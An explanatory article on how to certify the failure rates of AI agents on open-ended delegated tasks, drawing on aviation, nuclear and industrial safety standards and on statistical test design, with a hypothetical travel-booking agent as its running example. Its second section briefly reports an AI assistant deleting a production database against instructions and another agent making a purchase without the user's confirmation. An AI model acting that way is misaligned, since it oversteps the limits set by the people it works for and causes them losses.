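# Certifying the failure rates of AI agents on open-ended delegated tasks

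## Failure rates, certificates and delegated tasks

Certifying a system's failure rate means supporting with evidence the claim that the system fails no more often than a stated rate. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields have required such claims for decades. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions over many steps to complete a task, using tools such as a browser, a mail account or a payment card. A delegated task is work that a person hands over to the agent without supervising each step. Many delegated tasks are open-ended, meaning that nobody has listed all the acceptable outcomes and methods in advance.

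Someone who buys an agent for this kind of work wants to know how often it will fail, but usually finds a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the agent completed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that such a score leaves out much of what the buyer needs. They imagine two file-management agents with the same score, each right on 80 percent of its tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. The score may also misstate how many tasks an agent completed, because the tests can contain errors. In τ-bench, a widely used simulation of customer service, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, and Rabanser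 and colleagues kept only the other 26.

Accident reports alone do not show how often AI agents fail. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These cases prove that such failures happen, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many databases and purchases the same systems handled properly. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on testing safety-critical software, similarly explains that a counterexample shows that failure is possible but not whether the failure rate meets a required bound.

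### A travel agent made of software

A hypothetical firm that sends its staff to conferences has bought an office agent. A manager asks it to "sort out the team's travel for the conference". The agent looks up the dates, reads calendars to see who is going, searches for flights and hotels, pays with the company card and emails everybody an itinerary. All numbers given for this example are also invented.

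Before the sale, the vendor ran the agent on 300 jobs of this sort. Reviewers judged six of them failures because someone had a ticket for the wrong day or no hotel room, or because the firm had paid for something it could not use. The buyer will accept a failure rate of one job in 50.

The manager's message does not specify who counts as the team, how much the trip may cost, whether anyone would rather take the train, or whether the agent should ask before spending €6,000. A human assistant would fill some of these gaps from knowledge of the office and ask about the rest.

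### Faults, failures and rates

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms failure, error and fault as engineers use them. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, if the travel agent's calendar tool reads 3/4 as 4 March when the organisers meant 3 April, the tool's rule for reading dates is the fault. The rule does no harm when a conference starts on the 20th, but when one starts on 3 April, it puts the wrong date in the agent's notes, which is an error. The error leads to a failure if the agent buys tickets for March, but not if it first checks the conference website and corrects the date.

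Under their definition, a service also fails when it complies with a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. This matters a good deal for delegated work. If an agent books flights for everyone on the team list, as the message asked, and one of them has a medical condition that rules out flying, her ticket is useless. How far such unstated needs should count against an agent is disputed, but the classical definition allows them to count.

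The failure rate is the probability of failure per task, or the expected number of failures per hour, under a stated failure definition. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the per-input rate for a machine-learnt model as the fraction of inputs it gets wrong over an endless sequence drawn at random from a stated distribution. A system therefore has a failure rate only relative to a distribution of inputs. *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability*, which tested a control system at an experimental reactor in Idaho, similarly treats software reliability as dependent on both the defects in the program and the conditions of use that trigger them. For example, a firm whose conferences all start late in the month will never trigger the calendar fault.

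A rate also needs a unit, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, choose the unit according to what the system does. Failures per hour suit a system that actively controls a dangerous process, while failures per demand suit one that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. For activities with a natural mission, the useful figure may be the probability of completing the mission without failure. They suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour for flight-control electronics, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

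For the travel agent, the obvious unit is the job, which corresponds to a demand. At a failure rate of 2 percent per job, a firm that delegates 50 jobs a year should expect one spoiled trip a year, and a firm that delegates 500 should expect ten. A director who wants a season of 30 trips without a single failure needs the mission figure, the probability that all 30 succeed, which is only about 55 percent if the trips fail independently.

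Process engineers calculate the failure rate they must require from the number of accidents they can tolerate. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) do this in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* for a valve system that relieves pressure at an industrial flare. If the system has to act twice a year, it may fail at most once in 200 demands. If it has to act twenty times a year, it may fail at most once in 2,000, because the tolerable number of accidents per year is the same.

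### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a claim that a named version of a system fails no more often than a stated rate, with stated confidence, on a stated population of tasks and under a stated definition of failure. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly argues that no software system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Anyone who claims dependability must therefore state the properties claimed, the assumptions about the environment, and the level of dependability, preferably as a number.

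The vendor's 300 runs could support a certificate stating, with 95 percent confidence, that version 4.2 of the agent makes an unusable booking or wastes money on no more than about 4 in 100 group-travel jobs like those in the test.

If the vendor swaps in a newer language model and sells the result as 4.3, the 300 runs remain evidence only about 4.2. The new model may well be better, but the buyer would have to take that on trust. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme for AI systems, modelled on aviation, that requires a new test whenever a developer materially updates the system or its domain of use changes.

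The task population can change the failure rate more than a new version of the agent does. Say that 240 of the 300 test jobs were domestic trips, with one failure, and 60 were international, with five. The overall failure rate of 2 percent is an average of 0.4 percent on domestic trips and 8.3 percent on international ones, weighted by their shares of the test. The same agent would fail on 8.3 percent of jobs for a firm that sends people only abroad, and on about 4.4 percent for a firm with an even mix. The National Research Council gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was dependable there but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where assumptions about its operating environment no longer held. For agents, the task population includes even the wording of requests. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a booking agent that handles "departing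 Friday morning" but books the wrong flight for a colleague who wrote "Friday AM".

The number of failures among the same 300 jobs depends on how failure is defined. If the reviewers count every job that a person had to touch up afterwards, they find 30 failures. If they count unusable bookings and wasted money, they find six. If they count only losses above €5,000 and private data sent outside the firm, they find none. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limits on the failure rate are about 13, 4 and 1 percent, so the limit is well above zero even when no failures are found. A vendor who quotes the 1 percent limit without the definition behind it tells the buyer very little.

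### Confidence

Six failures in 300 jobs is a rate of 2 percent, but the certificate sets the limit at 4 percent because the test is only a sample and may have included unusually easy jobs. An agent with a true failure rate of 4 percent would average twelve failures in 300 jobs, and would have six or fewer less than one time in twenty. A tester who sees six failures can therefore rule out rates of 4 percent and above, with about a one in twenty risk of being wrong.

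A certificate's 95 percent confidence means that a tester who always sets limits this way will set them at or above the true failure rate in at least 95 percent of tests. It does not mean that 95 percent of jobs succeed, or that the next booking has a 95 percent chance of going well.

Short trials show why the limit matters more than the observed rate. If the buyer tries the agent on twenty jobs and it succeeds at all of them, the observed failure rate is zero. But an agent that fails on one job in ten will succeed at all twenty about one time in eight.

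For the same test results, a higher confidence level gives a looser upper limit on the failure rate. The same six failures support a limit of about 3 percent at 80 percent confidence, about 4 percent at 95, and nearly 5 percent at 99. A vendor who may choose the confidence level after seeing the results can therefore choose which limit to report. Regulators do not always prevent this, since a requirement can set an exact failure rate but leave the confidence level to judgement. For example, a report by STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, quotes a national requirement that a reactor's emergency shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence".

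### Required, actual and demonstrable rates

Littlewood and Strigini treat specifying a dependability level, building a system that achieves it, and validating that it has done so as separate problems, each hard for its own reasons. For an agent, the corresponding questions are how often it may fail, how often it does fail, and how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate. People arguing about whether an agent is reliable enough tend to conflate these questions.

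In the travel case, the buyer requires a failure rate of at most 2 percent. Suppose the agent's actual rate is 1.5 percent, but neither buyer nor vendor knows this, and the vendor can demonstrate only that the rate is below about 4 percent. The agent meets the buyer's requirement, but the buyer does not have enough evidence that it does. More testing could provide that evidence without any change to the agent. If the actual rate were 3 percent, more testing would not help, and the vendor would have to improve the agent or narrow its work.

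Someone has to choose the required rate, because no test result can determine it. Levy and Perl assign this choice to a public authority, which sets the acceptable failure probability and the domain of use before testing. The system passes only if the test's upper bound on its failure probability does not exceed the acceptable level. They compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. Their testing tools deal with neural networks under small changes of input, which is much narrower than an office job, but an authority could set the acceptable level in the same way for systems tested with other tools. In *New Paper*, a post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that accuracy in high-stakes autonomous work must reach somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before the unpredictability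 of the remaining failures stops mattering. They present this as their view, and a reader could accept all their measurements and still choose a different threshold.

The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate may be far higher than the required one. Civil aviation's best-known figure is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can validate complex software to such levels with available methods, but they do not conclude that the requirement is meaningless. A society may have good reason to want a rate that it cannot verify, though it then has to decide what to do about systems whose makers merely assert that they meet it.

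### Why a reactor shutdown system is easier

A reactor's shutdown system monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure, and stops the reactor when one of them leaves its permitted range. Lundteigen and colleagues interpret a demand on a safety function as a "predefined process state or event" that requires a response. For the shutdown system, "predefined" means that engineers have decided before the system runs which states call for a shutdown. The correct response to those states is to shut down in time.

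Statistical testing can, at least in principle, give an upper bound on a device's probability of failure per demand. EDF Energy (2024), which operates nuclear power stations in Britain, describes three conditions for this. Testers must generate random tests from a model of the device's anticipated use, known as its operational profile. The result of one test must not influence another, and a correctness checker must detect every failure.

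Nearly all of these conditions are hard to meet for the travel agent. No one has a model for sampling the next thousand vague requests that managers will type. One job may affect the next if the agent keeps notes or the card reaches its limit. Two competent human assistants would book different trips for the same team, so a checker cannot compare the agent's result with a single right answer. Rabanser and colleagues note that classical reliability assumes a well-defined failure, a known distribution of demands and bounded operating conditions, and they regard all three as currently ill-defined for agents in general.

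Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring what they can now, such as how consistently an agent succeeds on repeated attempts, while the formal definitions are developed. They point out that software reliability engineering began the same way, with people counting defects before they had a theory. This approach is in tension with the National Research Council's position that dependability has little meaning until somebody has made the claimed properties explicit. The two are compatible as long as nobody treats the measurements as a certificate. A buyer can use a consistency score to help choose between two agents, but not to work out how many trips will go wrong next year. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as a first step towards formal guarantees.

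The buyer could avoid much of the difficulty by narrowing the job to booking return rail tickets for named people, on given dates, under a set price. That job comes close to having a predefined demand and a response that a program can check, so the vendor could test an agent on it much as EDF Energy describes. But an ordinary booking form already handles most of this narrower job, and the manager wrote "sort out the team's travel" to avoid filling one in.

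## How safety-critical fields set a required failure rate

The travel agent's buyer simply chose to accept one failed job in 50. Safety regulators usually work out an acceptable failure rate from the harm a failure could cause. They set a maximum rate for that harm, then divide it among the systems that could cause it.

### Severity classes in civil aviation

In the United States, the main rule for the systems of large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, describes one accepted way to comply with it. Engineers first list the failure conditions, which are the effects that failures or errors, alone or together, can have on the aeroplane and the people in it. They then classify each condition by how severe its effects are, and the class determines how often the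 condition is allowed to occur.

| Class | Typical effects | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
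| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The word "about" has a fairly definite meaning here. The FAA lets a calculated value exceed the limit by a factor of two for major conditions and three for the two worst classes, because data on component failures are rarely precise. It requires no calculation for minor conditions, since ordinary industry practice is good enough. The frequency terms also have verbal definitions, in which a remote condition may occur several times in the life of a number of aeroplanes of one type, while an extremely improbable one should not occur in the combined life of all aeroplanes of that type.

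The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses matching classes and terms. Its rules for cockpit instruments, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, show how closely a required failure rate can depend on the definition of failure. An attitude display shows pilots how far the aeroplane is pitching and rolling. The probability that it gives dangerously incorrect information without a warning should be extremely remote, and "dangerously incorrect" generally means an error of more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in roll. A test engineer can measure those errors, but nobody has a similar threshold for how unsuitable a hotel must be before the travel agent has failed.

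For failure conditions that arise only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA requires engineers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's real length. Averaging over the whole flight could hide the danger. For example, if a condition has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing and the average flight lasts ten hours, the average is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. Dividing by one hour instead gives 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit.

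### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA recounts how the British Civil Aviation Authority took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10 percent of them came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. For the new aeroplane, such accidents should therefore happen less than once in ten million hours:

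10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This was a limit on all catastrophic system failures together. Checking it meant analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities, which the authority found impractical. It therefore assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The European advisory text *AMJ 25.1309* starts from the same accident rate and 10 percent share. Neither that share nor the count of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions was a precise measurement. If an aeroplane had a thousand such conditions, the same reasoning would give a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour for each.

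Littlewood and Strigini check whether a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is sensible by applying it to a fleet. They put the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 for 1,000 aircraft flying a total of 100 million hours over 30 years, which is roughly nine hours a day for each aircraft. They consider the requirement reasonable because the system is probably one of many on the aircraft that could cause a disaster.

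If an aeroplane had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions across all its systems, each occurring at exactly the permitted rate, the same fleet could expect ten catastrophes. But the FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because aeroplanes designed under the whole body of guidance have been acceptably safe in service. Under that guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

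Aviation's best-known required failure rate rests partly on a rough division and partly on decades of flight experience. Someone setting a required rate for AI agents could easily copy the division, but would need to know how often the same work goes wrong now and roughly how many kinds of serious failure an agent can produce.

### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, railways and many kinds of machinery use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each with a band of permitted failure rates that depends on how often the safety function has to act. Functions that have to act no more than once a year are classed as low demand. Those that act more often, or all the time, have limits per hour.

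| Level | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns use different units, though people easily misread them as one scale. The strictest limit in the first column, 10⁻⁵, is also the loosest in the second. A year has nearly 10⁴ hours, so a continuous function at 10⁻⁸ per hour would fail dangerously about once in 10,000 years.

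Suppose dangerous pressure builds up in a tank once in ten years, and the operator can tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years. The relief system may then fail on at most one demand in 500, or 2 × 10⁻³, so it must meet SIL 2. The travel agent's limit of one failed job in 50 would numerically fall within the SIL 1 band, although booking a hotel is not a safety function.

The standard does not allow claims of a rate below the bottom of the SIL 4 bands for a single safety system. Some customers have asked for lower rates. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains whose probability of failure had to be less than 10⁻¹² per hour, a thousandth of the lowest rate in the table.

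### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives a manufacturer no reason to reduce risk further once the system meets it. British safety law adds a duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call making risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that this means weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

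*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, combined this duty with limits. It suggested that a yearly risk of death is generally intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to someone else's activity. Regulators would not usually ask for further reductions below about 1 in a million. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost far too much for what it achieves.

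For example, a guard on a machine might halve the yearly chance of a fatal accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.001 deaths on average. If the employer values a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £2,000. A guard costing £3,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer would probably still have to fit it because £3,000 is not grossly more than £2,000. The employer would probably not have to pay £200,000 for a redesign with the same benefit. British courts have not fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so cases between these two are open to argument.

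Aviation has a narrower duty of the same kind. The FAA's rule requires manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures as far as practical, even where the calculated probabilities are already low. A certificate could show that an agent's failure rate is below a limit, but a buyer applying the ALARP principle would also ask which easy precautions the vendor had left out, such as requiring confirmation before any large payment.

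### Dividing a target among components

To derive a pump's required reliability from a limit on crashes, engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harmful event and works down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of the failures in each combination, then add the results.

In a worked example from the FAA, seven combinations can cause the same catastrophic condition, and one of them requires two components to fail. The first fails once in ten million hours, so its chance of failing during a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second fails four times in a million hours, but a failure goes unnoticed until the next check, which can be up to 1,000 hours later, so the example uses a 4 in 1,000 chance that it has already failed. The probability of both failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

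The seven combinations have a total probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, just inside the limit, but the design still does not comply because the aeroplane would spend too many flights one failure away from disaster. In pairs like this one, the rule allows a hidden failure a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and the second component exceeds it. The rule also limits the risk that remains once a hidden failure has occurred, and two other combinations exceed that limit.

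The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer shows that they are independent, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A vendor might have a second copy of the same language model check the travel agent's bookings. If each copy went wrong on 2 percent of jobs, the vendor could not claim a combined rate of 0.04 percent, because both copies might misread the same dates in the same way.

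Littlewood and Strigini say that the required failure rate for a computer inside a larger system should ideally come from a model of the whole system. Analysts treat the computer's failure rate as an unknown and find the values that would keep the system acceptably safe. To do this, they need to know how the computer can fail and how likely each kind of failure is to cause an accident. An office agent whose payment card has a low limit can therefore be allowed to overspend more often than one with access to the firm's bank account.

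Aircraft certification does not assign a failure rate to flight crews, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify their errors. Engineers may still rely on a pilot to respond to a failure, but they must show, with simulator or flight tests if necessary, that the pilot will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, Congress told the FAA to emphasise documenting pilots' response times.

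The agency also exempts some evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from the probability requirements. Because so many factors can lead to an evacuation, no one can determine how likely each scenario is. The FAA instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations for the equipment. In this respect, an open-ended task such as "sort out the team's travel" is more like an evacuation than a pump failure. The aviation precedent suggests that a regulator can test the parts that have a clear function, such as a spending limit, without setting an overall failure rate for the task.

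### Why software usually has no number

Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's requirement of 10⁻⁹ excluded software faults. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple systems, but recognises that complex ones can have more states than anyone can list or test. For complex systems it accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be.

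For software, the FAA recognises DO-178C, the current version of a standard from the aviation body RTCA. It has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome. The standard states that a level does not imply a failure rate.

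A test can execute a faulty statement without revealing the fault. For example, a test with a conference on 20 April would miss the travel agent's calendar fault. DO-178C also requires reviews and tests against the written requirements. These might well catch the error, but completing them does not show how many similar errors remain.

Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard gives numerical targets for random hardware failures at the higher levels. For software, it lists development and testing methods and recommends them more strongly as the level rises.

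There are good reasons for treating software differently. A bearing's maker may have measured how often bearings fail from wear by testing thousands of them, but software does not wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that software often performs functions no earlier system performed, so past designs are of limited help, and that a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output. If a regulator demanded 10⁻⁹ anyway, developers would mostly submit numbers they could not support, because the necessary tests would take far too long.

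Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless consider it unreasonable for an industry that quantifies its other risks to exempt software. Leaving out software that can cause a catastrophe has the same effect on the total as assigning it a failure probability of zero. In the fault-tree example, a software fault that caused the condition once in ten million hours would contribute about a hundred times as much risk as all seven hardware combinations together. They also argue that building the same function in hardware would not solve the problem, because equally complex hardware can contain design mistakes too.

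The objection is right about the arithmetic, but it does not show that aircraft software is unsafe, and the FAA can point to a good record in service. However, that record belongs to conventional software, where engineers can trace the code back to written requirements. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) says that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be difficult to describe fully in written requirements. For such systems, regulators can neither measure the tiny failure rates nor rely fully on the usual substitute.

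### Machine learning and the regulators

Functional-safety bodies were wary of artificial intelligence for a long time. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using it to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above. More recent documents are meant to guide engineers in using it. ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in 2024, and ISO published PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, later that year. Both concern AI in safety-related functions of products and machinery, which is very different from an agent that handles vague requests in an office.

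EASA has gone further towards regulation, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency sorts AI systems by their relationship with the human user. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and that a second will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) adds that the first proposal is meant to leave room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

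A delegated agent that nobody supervises step by step is closer to Level 3, which EASA addressed in draft technical guidance in June 2026. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. EASA (2026) says the draft completes the technical scope of its current AI plan. The consultation closed on 12 August, so the guidance most relevant to autonomous agents is still at an early stage.

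These discussions include language models, but mostly as assistants or as a subject for further work. Aviación al Día describes the 2025 proposal as covering technologies from machine learning to generative AI. At an EASA event, the Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant that uses a language model. EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its September 2026 conference.

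EASA's paper sets no failure rate for a learned component. EASA wants developers to show that the system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, that their data are representative, and that someone will notice if performance declines after deployment. This evidence would be hard to supply for an open-ended agent. EASA also suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for. The travel agent's vendor could rule out medical evacuations or trips to war zones, but would struggle to describe the limits of "sort out".

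EASA's approach to AI tools in aviation organisations is easier to apply to AI agents. It suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody independently verifies all of its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. Under the same rule, an AI travel agent might not need a certificate if an employee checked every flight and hotel before it paid, but the checking would use up some of the time the firm bought the agent to save.

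## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The vendor's 300 test jobs supported a claim that the travel agent fails on at most about 4 percent of jobs, twice the rate its buyer will accept. The number of jobs needed depends on the failure-rate limit, the confidence level and the number of failures in the test. The calculation is simplest when there are no failures.

### Tests with no failures

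Suppose an agent fails on each job with probability p, whatever happened on the jobs before. It succeeds at one job with probability 1 − p, and at n jobs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run of successes so long that an agent failing at rate p would manage it with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the length of the test:

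n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For the buyer's limit of 2 percent at 95 percent confidence, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0202, or 148.3, so the vendor needs 149 jobs without a failure.

| Limit on the failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

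Raising the confidence from 90 to 99 percent only doubles the length of the test, while a failure-rate limit ten times stricter makes it ten times longer. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) derives the same formula for devices that detect hidden contraband. It warns that very strict requirements can lead to "impossibly large numbers" of tests, and recommends looking for another method of verification in such cases.

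At 95 percent confidence and for small p, n is about 3 ÷ p, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Conversely, n successes without a failure support a limit of about 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. For example, a hundred operations without a death are still compatible with a death rate as high as 3 percent.

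People easily confuse reliability and confidence, the two percentages in such a claim. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army guide for statisticians, tells an imaginary client that 29 runs without a failure show 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. They actually show 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. Showing what the client wanted, 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence, takes 45 runs without a failure.

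### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 1 − C. For one failure, it is the value of U that solves

(1 − U)ⁿ + nU(1 − U)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − C

The first term is the probability of no failures and the second is the probability of exactly one. Each further failure adds a term. Statisticians call the result the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound, and it gave the limit of about 4 percent for six failures in 300 jobs. Scholz (2007) explains that "exact" means the bound's lowest probability of covering the true rate equals the stated confidence.

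Each failure that a test plan allows increases the number of runs required. For a limit of 0.1 percent, the test takes 2,995 runs if no failures are allowed and about 4,740 if one is. A vendor may still prefer a plan that allows failures, because the zero-failure test rejects most agents that are only moderately better than the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, completes 2,995 runs without a failure only about 22 percent of the time.

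| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 82% |

Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. All five plans have a consumer's risk of 5 percent, so the extra runs mainly benefit the vendor by lowering the producer's risk. An agent's failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the limit for it to have a 95 percent chance of passing the zero-failure test.

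If the travel agent's true failure rate is 1.5 percent and the limit is 2 percent, the agent would pass the 149-job test only about one time in ten. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the vendor would need a test of about 4,500 jobs that allowed up to 74 failures.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A vendor whose agent fails once in 2,995 runs might continue to 4,740 runs and use the one-failure plan instead, then continue to 6,290 if the agent fails again. Each plan alone has a 5 percent risk of passing an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1 percent, but using all three in sequence raises the risk to about 9 percent because the agent gets three chances to pass.

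A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every run without increasing this risk, as long as the tester sets the stopping rules beforehand. Abraham Wald developed such tests during the Second World War. The tester chooses a good failure rate and a bad one, here 0.05 and 0.1 percent, and tracks the ratio of the probability of the results so far at the good rate to their probability at the bad rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each success raises it by about 0.05 percent, and each failure halves it. The tester accepts the agent if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to one fifth. These thresholds keep the consumer's risk at or below 5 percent and the producer's risk at or below 20 percent.

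Under this rule, an agent at the good rate needs about 14,700 runs on average, compared with 19,440 for the fixed plan that allows twelve failures. An agent at the bad rate needs about 8,500. One that fails on 1 percent of jobs is usually rejected at its third failure, after about 300 runs. But an agent that never fails needs about 5,990 runs, twice as many as in the zero-failure test. Sequential testing therefore saves the most runs when the agent is bad, and only moderately reduces the number needed to certify a good one.

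### A million years of testing

The best-known argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates comes from two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their model is a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. The probability that it fails at least once in t hours is

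1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

The program is deterministic, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures are unpredictable too. Butler and Finelli require a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. They imagine a test that runs several copies of the program until a set number of failures have occurred. If the program just meets the requirement, the first failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years to occur with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

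Even these times are underestimates. If the tester stops at the first failure and accepts a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good system, the test has a more than 50 percent chance of passing a system ten times worse. Waiting for three failures lowers that chance to about 2 percent, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Software developers normally repair faults as they find them, and reliability-growth models extrapolate the falling failure rate to estimate the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program handling ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would reach that rate after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last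 bug would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

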